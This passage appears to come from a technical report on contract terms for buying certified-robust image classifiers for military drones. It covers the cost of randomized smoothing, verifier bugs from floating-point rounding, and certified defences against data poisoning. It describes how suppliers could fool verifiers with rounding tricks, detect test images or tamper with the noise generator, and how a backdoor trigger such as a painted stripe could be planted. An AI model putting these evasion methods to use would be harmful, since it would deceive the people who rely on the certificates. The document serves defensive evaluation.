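The numbers below are illustrative, and a buyer would have to set them after trials with its own sensors.

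1. The supplier shall deliver a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The drone shall run the same classifier with the same σ.
2. A government laboratory shall test it once on 1,000 images that the supplier has not seen, drawn at random from mission imagery in a stated mix of vehicles, seasons and lighting.
3. For each image, the laboratory shall use 100 noisy copies to choose a label and 100,000 fresh copies to certify it, with α = 0.001 and noise that the laboratory generates.
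4. The classifier passes if it certifies the correct label at an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5 on at least 630 images. A refusal counts as a failure.
5. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, as on the drone, the classifier shall refuse no more than 5 per cent of unaltered images overall and 10 per cent in any category or lighting condition.
6. When a red team tries to force refusals with changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.4, the classifier shall refuse no more than 40 per cent of the images.
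7. After a refusal, the drone shall keep the vehicle in view, send the picture to an operator and release no weapon. It shall alert the operator if refusals exceed 15 per cent over ten minutes.

The threshold of 630 images gives the buyer 95 per cent confidence that certified accuracy exceeds 60 per cent across the whole population, and leaves a margin of a few images for wrong certificates. With a threshold of 600, a model whose true certified accuracy is exactly 60 per cent would have an even chance of passing.

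| Missing term | What a supplier could do |
|---|---|
| Noise level | Certify with one σ and deliver another, or offer a different model for each radius |
| Radius, distance and pixel scale | Meet "0.5" on a scale of 0 to 255, where it is 255 times smaller |
| Number of copies | Keep adding copies to a borderline picture and stop when the bound clears the threshold |
| α | Set it to 0.5, so that a picture exactly at the threshold passes half the time |
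| Single test with the laboratory's noise | Repeat the test and submit the luckiest run |
| Test set | Choose large, clear vehicles, or tune the model on the test pictures |
| Overall refusal ceiling | Refuse hard pictures and report accuracy on the rest |
| Ceiling for each condition | Refuse a large share of night pictures within the overall limit |
| Refusals under attack | Deliver a drone that a tiny change can silence |
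| Action after a refusal | Replace each refusal with "no target", which hides it from the operator |

The fourth and sixth terms support each other. Any image certified at 0.5 should still get an answer under a change of 0.4, so a model that certifies 630 images should refuse fewer than 40 per cent under attack. If the red team forces more refusals than that, the drone is probably not running the classifier that the laboratory certified.

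## The computing cost of certified models on fielded hardware

Under the model clause, the drone would run its network on 1,000 noisy copies of every picture, because a smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote over those copies. Bound propagation does its extra computation in the laboratory, where a verifier may spend minutes on each test image. The proof applies to the network itself, so in the field the network runs once per picture, with no added computation. A Lipschitz-bounded network also needs only one run per picture, which produces both the classification and a radius.

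### One camera at 30 frames a second

Suppose the drone has to certify every frame with 2,000 passes, each a run of the network on one noisy copy of the frame. At 30 frames a second, that makes 60,000 passes a second. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiplications and as many additions for a 224 by 224 colour picture, so the total is about 492 trillion operations a second.

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, an embedded module for robots launched in 2025, draws up to 130 watts. Its advertised peak of 2,070 trillion operations a second applies to four-bit numbers and a network with half its weights set to zero. With eight-bit numbers and without those zeros, the peak is about 517 trillion, and the vote would take 95 per cent of it. Software rarely gets close to the peak, so the table uses a third of it, an assumption that a buyer should replace with a measurement.

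| What the drone runs on each frame | Passes per frame | Trillion operations a second | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Vote for a label, without a radius | 100 | 25 | 19 |
| Vote in the model clause | 1,000 | 246 | 186 |
| Vote with a radius | 2,000 | 492 | 371 |

The configuration in the last row needs three modules, which a 100-watt-hour battery would power for 16 minutes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the drone would have to carry a way to cool them. It would also have to generate about 9 billion random numbers a second for the noise.

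Measured speeds are much lower. Park and colleagues cite about 110 seconds for 100,000 passes on one ImageNet picture with a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, 2,000 passes take 2.2 seconds, and a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 37 metres in that time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports timings on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded board, that work out to about 1,090 passes a second for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Keeping up with the camera would take 55 such boards. Research code is seldom tuned for speed, so a supplier could probably do better. The passes are independent, so extra processors would also shorten the delay.

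A drone could not run the models behind the best ImageNet results in the earlier table, because they need a diffusion denoiser before every pass. The denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used takes roughly 1.1 trillion multiplications per image, about 270 times as many as ResNet-50. On the same assumptions, running 2,000 passes per frame would draw about 100 kilowatts.

### Cheaper votes

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop calculating a radius in flight and vote over only 100 noisy copies of each picture, although the model then abstains more often. This is not an option for a drone whose runtime monitor checks a radius on every picture.

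The drone could also run the vote once per vehicle instead of once per frame. If a new vehicle appears every ten seconds, a vote of 2,000 passes averages 200 passes a second. But the drone would depend on its tracker to carry the label from frame to frame, and no certificate covers the tracker.

A third way to save computation is to stop sampling once the result is clear. In the Laplace-bridged comparison, one of Voráček's confidence sequences cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. Certified accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points at any radius tested, and each picture kept its own guarantee. Savings vary, though, and two other adaptive methods that Park and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 still used 59 and 73 per cent of the full 10,000 passes.

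### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues go further and replace the certificate with what they call a proxy, a check that takes little computation. The drone takes 50 votes to choose a label, then runs the network on one more noisy copy. It approves the label if the network's score for that label on the extra copy exceeds a threshold.

The laboratory sets that threshold beforehand by running the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures. Any picture that the proxy approves and the full certificate rejects counts as a possible false approval. To keep false approvals under attack below 5 per cent of all inputs, the share on the unaltered calibration pictures has to stay below

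Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

because an attack of length r could raise a share of that size to 5 per cent. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7 per cent at a radius of 0.14 and 0.41 per cent at 0.5. Such a low limit needs at least 244 calibration pictures, and with fewer the proxy approves nothing. A radius of 0.75 would need about 1,200.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06 per cent of inputs with 2,000 passes each. The proxy alone certified 56.11 per cent with 51 passes each. When the drone falls back on the full certificate after each rejection, the share rises to 72.35 per cent, with an average of 829 passes. Under the table's assumptions, the proxy alone would draw about 10 watts and the fallback version about 154.

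The fallback version's extra 2.29 percentage points are exactly the share of inputs that the proxy approved and the full certificate rejected, so this version does not make the model more robust than smoothing does. Some of those inputs may be robust, but nobody has proved it. The average of 829 passes assumes that the proxy rejects 39.9 per cent of inputs, but the standalone result implies 43.9 per cent, which would raise the average to about 907.

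The saving shrinks quickly at larger radii. At 0.5, the proxy rejects three quarters of inputs, and the fallback version needs 1,512 passes, only a quarter fewer than ordinary smoothing. The proxy alone certifies 29.0 per cent of inputs, compared with 54.7 per cent for smoothing. For a larger network with a denoiser, a heavier calibration using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture raised the share certified by the proxy at 0.5 from 37.5 to 49.8 per cent, still below the 68.4 per cent certified by smoothing.

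An average number of passes is also a poor basis for choosing a processor. In fog the proxy may reject every frame for several minutes, and an attacker can try to cause this. Each rejected frame requires slightly more computation than an ordinary certificate, so the drone needs either enough hardware for the full vote or a rule for skipping frames.

The 5 per cent limit is an average over all inputs, and error rates can differ between categories. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.12, trucks had the highest rate of possible false approvals of the ten categories, at 3.46 per cent against a calibration limit of 2.97. The full certificate did not support about 12 per cent of the approvals for pictures of cats and deer, twice the overall share. The errors cluster just above the threshold, so a buyer could reduce them by raising it, but fewer inputs would be approved. Zargarbashi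 and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. Sorting surveillance footage for an analyst fits that description better than approving a target does.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Laplace-bridged smoothing, from April 2026, replaces the votes with a calculation. It runs the network once and uses the network's slope at that picture to estimate how far the noise would spread the final scores. It then fits a standard probability distribution to the result and draws 100,000 samples from the distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network 100,000 times.

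The next table gives seconds per picture. The middle column shows the ordinary vote's time scaled down to 2,000 passes, assuming time is proportional to the number of passes.

| Processor and network | 100,000 passes | 2,000 passes (estimate) | Laplace-bridged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 data-centre processor, vision transformer, ImageNet | 123.5 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
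| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 690.9 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet, CIFAR-10 | 240.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

The headline speedup of 494 times comes from the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. On the other two processors, an ordinary vote of 2,000 passes would probably be faster than the new method, but the vote could certify a radius of at most 2.7σ instead of 3.8σ. All of the times are far longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames.

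A more serious problem is that the guarantee may not hold. The theory bounds the distance between the fitted distribution and another approximation when the spread is small, but it does not show that the calculated vote share is never too high. The results in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* suggest that it often is. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real sampling certified the correct label on 8.4 per cent of pictures at a radius of zero, while the new method reported 85.4 per cent. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4 and 67.0 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because a sample of 100,000 copies measures a vote share to within a fraction of a percentage point. For most of these pictures, the method seems to certify a label that does not have a majority in the real vote. A buyer can test a supplier's claim by running an ordinary vote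 on a few hundred of the certified pictures.

### A second network that predicts the vote

In RRISE, a June 2026 method, Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote share, so one pass replaces 10,000. To correct for overconfidence, the laboratory measures the second network's errors on a calibration set and subtracts a fixed allowance from every prediction. If the network predicts a share of 0.95 and the allowance is 0.05, the radius for σ = 0.25 falls from 0.41 to 0.32.

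On four datasets, RRISE's certified accuracy at a radius of zero was at most 0.84 percentage points below that of full sampling. The largest images were 64 by 64 pixels, and on those RRISE certified 27.4 per cent and full sampling 28.0 per cent. Preparing the training data takes so much computing that RRISE saves nothing overall until it has processed 50,000 to 100,000 images. One camera at 30 frames a second captures that many in less than an hour of flight, and the laboratory prepares the training data.

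These results allow a failure rate of 25 per cent, whereas a normal smoothing certificate allows 0.1 per cent. A buyer should ask for results at 1 per cent, the strictest level that Park and colleagues tested. The guarantee, like the proxy's, holds only on average.

### Quantizing a certified model

Suppliers often quantize a network for embedded hardware, which means storing its weights as, for example, eight-bit whole numbers. The power estimates above assume quantization. If the supplier quantizes the network after certification, the certificate no longer applies to the delivered model.

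For smoothing, the loss of certified radius from quantization is easy to limit. If the quantized network gives a different label on at most 2 per cent of the noisy copies, a vote share of 0.99 cannot fall below 0.97. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.16 before quantization would still be at least 0.94 afterwards. The laboratory can avoid this loss by repeating the test on the quantized network.

Rounding errors are a bigger problem for bound propagation. Rounding a weight between −1 and 1 to eight bits can change it by about 0.004. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1 could then be off by about 4, which may exceed the margin in the proof. These errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. The contractor should therefore quantize the network first, then run the verifier on the version that will be deployed and account for the processor's own rounding.

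### Comparing suppliers within a power limit

An adversarially trained network runs once per picture, with no vote over repeated runs. The extra computation comes in training, where a ten-step attack multiplies the computation per training step by about eleven. On the assumptions above, even a network that needs ten times the computation of ResNet-50 would use only about 2 watts. It has no certificate, but the power saved could go towards a larger model or another sensor.

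Lipschitz-bounded networks are the closest certified competitor to smoothing. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the best of these networks certified the correct label on 41.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.14, against 56.1 per cent for smoothing with 2,000 passes. That network has about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so even its single pass takes considerable computation. A fair competition would set the same limits on power and delay for all suppliers, and let each choose between more smoothing passes and a bigger network within those limits.

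That limit has to be in place before anyone fixes the drone's design. Diagnostic instruments for AI models also use power, processing and cooling, and the Department of Defense tells testers to discuss the trade-offs with engineers and programme managers as early as possible. Its guidebook also notes that the mandatory energy requirement for major systems covers energy use across a whole theatre of war, which AI components are unlikely to affect. That check could therefore miss a vote that drains a drone's battery. The solicitation should name the processor and set the highest power draw and longest delay allowed when every frame needs the full vote.

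## Errors in verifiers and certificates that a buyer can check

The processor named in the solicitation affects whether the proof holds. Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but a drone's processor rounds nearly every result. Verifiers can also contain ordinary software bugs. Either problem can produce a false certificate.

### Rounding errors in proofs

Processors usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 instead of 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer, so the result depends on the order of the steps. Software libraries use different orders on different processors, so the same network can produce slightly different scores in the laboratory and on the drone. LeCates and Wu acknowledge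 that their bound propagator, like the leading verifiers, is sound only if one ignores such rounding.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory either proves a property or finds a counterexample, on small networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error. Starting from that changed image, they adjusted the pixels in random steps of at most 0.0000002 of the brightness range until the network's label changed.

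Researchers tested 32 pictures from each of two datasets on five versions of the routine that runs the network's main layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. One version, which gives up some precision for speed, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, broke certificates without dimming the pictures or altering the models. They moved each input towards the nearest point where the label changes, stopped at the certified radius and searched the neighbouring floating-point numbers. The attack succeeded in more than half of attempts against random linear classifiers and in up to 15 per cent against a neural network for handwritten digits. Those rates depend on measuring the length of the change with ordinary software, which can round it down. Using a guaranteed upper limit on the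 length instead lowered the rates, but not to zero.

Such errors probably matter little for an honestly built image classifier. Some of the changes that Jin and colleagues describe are inside the radius by a margin that appears only at the 13th decimal place. Pixel values in a stored image change in steps of 1/255, so an intruder on a drone's data link could not encode such changes.

A dishonest supplier can make the errors far larger. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network around the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is greater than 2⁵³. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver can add the numbers in another order, lose the 1 to rounding and get 0, so it concludes that one of the two labels never occurs. The network fooled MIPVerify at all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three solvers.

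An inspector would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2.1. At least 92 per cent of these disguised networks still fooled all three solvers. The researchers also used this method to add a backdoor to a digit classifier. The extended network passed verification exactly as the original did, but brightening the top-left pixel could trigger any behaviour the attacker chose. Adding a tiny random change to the weights defeats this attack, though they expect that others are possible.

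A verifier that rounds every bound outwards avoids MIPVerify's mistake, but its proof may still not apply to the network on the drone if the drone uses different arithmetic. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit. A supplier could use this difference as a hidden switch, so that the network labels trucks correctly in the laboratory's 64-bit calculation but mislabels them on the drone's 32-bit processor.

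Claiming a smaller radius than the one proved does not reliably guard against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard consider proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, but reject the idea because a network's designer can magnify rounding errors to any size. Jin and colleagues found that even subtracting 0.1 from a radius was not always enough.

A sound proof has to include a limit on the rounding error. If each score computed on the drone can differ from its exact value by at most E, rounding cannot displace the correct label when its exact score exceeds every other score by more than 2E. The worst-case limit can be large. A neuron that adds 1,000 products, each no larger than 1, could be off by about 0.06 in 32-bit arithmetic, and by nearly 500 if the processor keeps the running total in 16 bits.

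Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a solution. These networks add whole numbers, and such sums are exact in any order as long as the total fits in the available digits, so the laboratory and the drone can get identical results.

### False smoothing certificates

Randomized smoothing also has a rounding problem. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) starts with a classifier of a single number *x* that outputs 1 if (*x* − *a*) + *a* equals *x* after rounding, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal. In floating point they are almost always equal when *x* was made by adding noise to *a*, because the addition leaves a trace in the last digits of *x*, but they often differ when *x* is a noisy copy of another number.

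With a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the standard calculation certified a radius of 1.26 around a, but the smoothed label changes at zero, which is 0.82 away.

A classifier can use the same trick to recognize noisy copies of particular pictures. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with 100 per cent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, which they had sorted into two classes, even though every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.0. A supplier who obtained the acceptance images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary one for all other images. Voráček and Hein compare the danger to the diesel cars that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

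Withholding the test images blocks this fraud. Voráček and Hein also provide a sound version of smoothing that takes almost no extra time on stored images. It gave very similar certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested, so a laboratory has little reason to use the unsound version.

Smoothing also assumes that the base classifier's answers do not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. A laboratory that can only query the contractor's software cannot tell whether the software counts its calls. The laboratory can shuffle the noisy copies of different pictures and restart the software often, but inspecting the code would be safer.

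Tampering with the random numbers used in smoothing can also make its robustness estimates wrong. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. To produce normally distributed noise, NumPy starts with 64 random bits. Eight choose a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign and most of the rest set the position within the slice. By altering one bit in every 64, they could make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81.

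The tampered generator still passed the randomness tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends, at their default settings. Those tests check for patterns in streams of bits, but the smoothing theorem holds only if the noise has exactly the right distribution. For example, a generator that produced noise with half the stated σ would double every reported radius.

Defence buyers have particular reason to worry about compromised random number generators. Dahiya and colleagues recall that the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a backdoor, which became part of a standard and the default in a commercial cryptography library. A laboratory should generate its own noise, compare it with a normal distribution and recompute some certificates with an unrelated generator. The drone's generator needs the same inspection because the drone's classifier also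 takes a vote over noisy copies of its input.

### How the verification competition handles wrong answers

The annual verification competition also shows how often verifiers make mistakes. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so when two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

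Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, one verifier might prove that no change of up to 0.01 alters the label, while another might submit a change of 0.0100001 that does.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the original specification with no tolerance. They then ran the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample refuted any opposing proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample was classed as borderline. It earned full points but did not count against a verifier that had reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that rounding can still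 affect the result when an output is extremely close to the boundary.

A contract needs a similar rule that makes the drone's own software the reference. Otherwise a supplier could dismiss a counterexample because it does not reproduce on a different computer.

Eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one incorrect result in the main track in 2026. Incorrect results include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 incorrect results, partly because a late bug damaged the counterexamples it wrote out. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one.

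A verifier with few penalties may still be unsound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a property as proven if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search can miss an extreme. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 such results, because it accepts a reported proof as correct unless another entrant produces a valid counterexample.

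### Tests with known answers

Two sets of problems in the competition test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, and its creator knows that exactly half of the puzzles have a solution. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle, and a second output rules out values between true and false. A counterexample therefore exists only when the puzzle has a solution. The basic verifier SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results on this set.

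SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks such as projected gradient descent. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 14 correct proofs and 45 correct counterexamples, and got one problem wrong. PyRAT also reported 14 correct proofs but found only seven counterexamples. It left the other 39 problems unanswered and had no incorrect results, while NeuralSAT had eight. For acceptance, an unanswered problem is much less harmful than a false proof, because certified accuracy counts an unanswered problem as a failure.

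Another verifier, ACT, checks itself by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the actual values inside the network with the bounds it has calculated. A single value outside the bounds reveals a bug. A government laboratory could apply the same check to any verifier that discloses its bounds.

As with red-teaming, a pass does not prove that nothing is wrong. ACT had its ten incorrect results despite the self-check.

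### Proofs that another program can check

A buyer does not have to trust the verifier if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

To prove robustness, a verifier shows that the conditions for a counterexample contradict each other. Consider again the toy network with the margin m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.4, for x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need m ≤ 0. Call the two neurons' outputs y₁ and y₂, and split the range at zero. When x is positive, the network's conditions are

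m = y₁ − y₂ + 0.4, y₁ = x, y₂ = x

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives m = 0.4, which contradicts m ≤ 0. The other case leads to the same contradiction, so no counterexample exists.

Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that if a set of linear conditions has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces an impossible statement, such as 0.4 ≤ 0. A proof of unsatisfiability therefore contains the tree of cases and a list of weights for each final case. In the example, the weights for the three equations are 1, 1 and −1.

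The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole range and calculates the sums with exact fractions. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the weights. If a rounding error has changed a weight so much that the sum no longer gives a contradiction, the checker rejects the proof. Such an error might make the buyer reject a valid certificate, but it would not make the buyer accept a false one.

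Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this type to the verifier Marabou in 2022. Marabou also records the steps by which it narrows each neuron's range, so the checker can confirm them. In 2025, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who developed NeuralSAT, proposed a format that stores only the tree and a record of which neurons are active in each case. Several verifiers can produce such a tree, but the checker itself has to find the contradiction in each case.

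The size of the proof file a supplier must deliver depends on the number of cases and the number of weights stored for each. A proof with 10,000 cases and 1,000 weights per case holds ten million numbers, or about 80 megabytes at eight bytes each. One with a million cases and 300,000 weights per case would take 2.4 terabytes, unless most of the weights were zero. Leaving out the weights shrinks the file but makes the check slower.

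A smoothing certificate has no equivalent proof because it depends on a random sample, so the laboratory has to repeat the sampling.

### Formally verified certifiers

The checker itself may have bugs. Developers can reduce this risk by writing the checker in a language such as Lean and proving that it accepts only valid proofs. The buyer then has to trust Lean's small core instead of the whole checker.

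They can do the same for a program that calculates radii. Lipschitz-bounded networks are good candidates because the calculation is short, and Voráček and Hein expect the rounding errors to be very small and easy to track.

Even this short calculation can go wrong. Programmers often use power iteration to estimate how far a layer can stretch its input. This method repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a test vector. In exact arithmetic, the estimate can be too low but never too high. If it is 5 per cent too low in each of ten layers, the certified radius comes out 67 per cent too large. A formally verified certifier therefore has to use a method that never underestimates the stretch.

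### What the supplier has to deliver

For an independent check of a deterministic proof, the buyer needs the following items. Some trust remains even when every item is present.

| Item | What the laboratory can do with it | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, after quantization | Confirm that the proof and the drone use the same network | That nobody changes the file after inspection |
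| Specification, test images and preprocessing steps | Confirm the radius, the pixel scale and the correct labels | That the property matters for the mission |
| Proof for each certified image | Check the result without trusting the verifier | That the checker has translated the network correctly |
| Checker, with source code | Inspect it, or write a second one | The compiler and the computer that run it |
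| Exact runtime, including processor, software versions, precision and order of addition | Reproduce the drone's arithmetic | That the processor works as documented |

The runtime will probably be the hardest item to obtain. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact arithmetic, and they suggested that verifiers state which runtimes their results cover. A routine software update can change the order of addition, so the contract should require a new check after each update.

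The buyer should also keep the proof files. If someone later finds a bug in the checker, the laboratory can run a corrected version on the same files and learn which certificates were false. That would be much stronger evidence of a latent defect than a general report that the verifier had contained bugs.

### Bugs in attack software

The laboratory can check a successful attack without trusting the software that found it, even though, as supporters of proof can point out, red teams also rely on software with bugs. It can measure the change to the picture, feed the picture into the delivered system and see the wrong label. For a smoothed classifier it has to repeat the vote, and for a printed patch it has to repeat the flight under similar conditions.

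A failed attack produces no adversarial example that the buyer can rerun. If a bug made the attack software move pixels in the direction that reduces the network's error, the software would find almost no adversarial examples and the model would look very robust. The laboratory can catch gross faults by first running the software on a model with known weaknesses, much as SoundnessBench tests verifiers.

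Both kinds of error tend to favour the supplier, because a false proof raises certified accuracy and a missed attack raises accuracy under attack. The buyer can check the two methods against each other by having the red team attack certified images within their certified radii. If an attack succeeds on an image with a deterministic certificate, the verifier, the specification or the runtime is wrong. With smoothing, the cause could also be one of the rare failures that α allows. The contract should require the supplier to explain every such case before acceptance, even if the model meets its overall thresholds.

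## Proofs against poisoned training data and backdoors

A drone's classifier can pass every test described so far and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Suppose somebody adds pictures of trucks with a red stripe across the roof to the supplier's training data, each labelled "bus". The finished model may label ordinary trucks correctly and earn valid certificates on the government's test images, because none of those images shows a striped truck. An enemy crew can then paint a stripe on its truck to have it classified as a bus. The stripe changes the picture by far more than any radius a supplier could certify. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar attack on a lane-detection system, triggered by a traffic cone.

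The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning among the risks that the Pentagon's new AI security policy must address. A proof against poisoning usually assumes a limit on how many training examples an attacker can add, remove or change. Some proofs also assume a limit on the size of each change.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. Each training example belongs to only one part, so adding or removing an example can change at most one network's vote.

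Suppose 250 networks each learn from about 200 of 50,000 pictures. For one test picture, 150 networks vote "truck", 60 vote "bus" and 40 vote for other labels. A poisoned example can at worst turn one "truck" vote into a "bus" vote, which narrows the gap of 90 by two. The vote therefore tolerates

(150 − 60) / 2 = 45

added or removed examples, or 0.09 per cent of the training set. After 45 such changes the two labels are tied at 105 votes each, so the figure drops to 44 if the tie-breaking rule favours "bus". Altering an existing picture or its label counts as one removal and one addition, so the same vote tolerates only 22 altered examples.

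The proof requires that a change to one example leave every other part unchanged. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each picture to a part using a number calculated from that picture alone, such as the sum of its pixel values. If they had assigned pictures to parts in rotation, one extra picture would have moved all the later ones into different parts. They also sort the pictures within each part and fix the random seed for training.

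The next table shows their results. The median is the number of additions or removals at which the ensemble still has a certified accuracy of 50 per cent. Training time is the total for all the networks on one graphics processor.

| Images | Networks | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Clean accuracy of one network (%) | Median changes tolerated | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9 | 77.0 | 448 | 6.6 |
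| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4 | 49.5 | 509 | 13.5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2 | 73.9 | 20 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2 | 56.4 | 9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 5 | 2.4 |

The tolerance of 45 in the worked example is therefore far above the typical tolerance for 250 networks on CIFAR-10, which is 5, or 0.01 per cent of the training set. Using more networks makes a wider vote gap possible, but each network learns from fewer pictures and makes more mistakes.

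The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn general visual features from all the pictures and use the labels from its own part. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0 per cent of pictures correctly and tolerated a median of 392 changed labels. It would suit a ministry that collects its own drone imagery and pays an outside firm to label it.

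*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the tolerance by using each example in several networks according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If that is right, voting across parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the main way to improve it is to use networks that learn from less data.

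The vote also protects against triggers. If 30 poisoned examples entered the training data and the winning label for a striped truck leads by more than 60 votes, the ensemble would have given the same label without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection also requires that the trigger not fool a model trained on clean data. The drone has to run all 250 networks on each picture, which is a quarter of the 1,000 passes in the model clause for smoothing, but it also has to store 250 sets of weights.

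### Bounding what training can produce

A supplier who wants to field a single network can instead try to bound the training process. Sosnin and colleagues calculate limits on the value each weight could have after training, under any attack the threat model allows. If every network within those limits gives a test picture the same label, the poison cannot have changed that label. This again uses bound propagation, but the bounds must be calculated for the weights at each training step as well as for the picture at each layer.

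The limits widen quickly. Suppose training adjusts a weight by 0.1 times the average pull from a batch of 100 examples, and caps each example's pull at 1 in either direction. Replacing one example can move the average by 0.02 and the weight by 0.002. If every batch could contain one poisoned example, the weight could be off by 2 in either direction after 1,000 steps. Many weights in a trained network are well below 1, so limits this wide would prove nothing. The true limits are wider still, because a change in one weight alters the later pulls on all the others.

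*FullCert* (2024) was the first method to give deterministic bounds that cover changes to the training data and the test image together. Sosnin and colleagues note that it assumes small changes to all the training examples, whereas their own method also covers an attacker who replaces a few examples with arbitrary data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids loose bounds by writing all of training as one optimisation problem, so an exact solver can in principle either prove robustness or find a poisoning attack that works. The problem grows with the number of weights, examples and training steps, so the approach is unlikely to work for large networks. For now, these methods suit something like a small steering network better than a truck classifier.

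### Certificates for poison and trigger together

An attacker who plants a backdoor changes both the training data and the picture that the drone sees. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines partition voting with randomized smoothing to cover both. Suppose the attacker can corrupt a share q of the networks and add a trigger of ℓ2 length δ, and the drone adds noise of standard deviation σ to its pictures. If "truck" wins a share p of the votes, its share after the attack is at least

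(1 − q) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − q)/(1 − q)) − δ/σ)

The fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) is the lowest possible share for "truck" among the uncorrupted networks, and the rest of the expression is the usual smoothing formula. With 5 of 100 networks corrupted (q = 0.05), p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, "truck" keeps at least 75 per cent of the votes.

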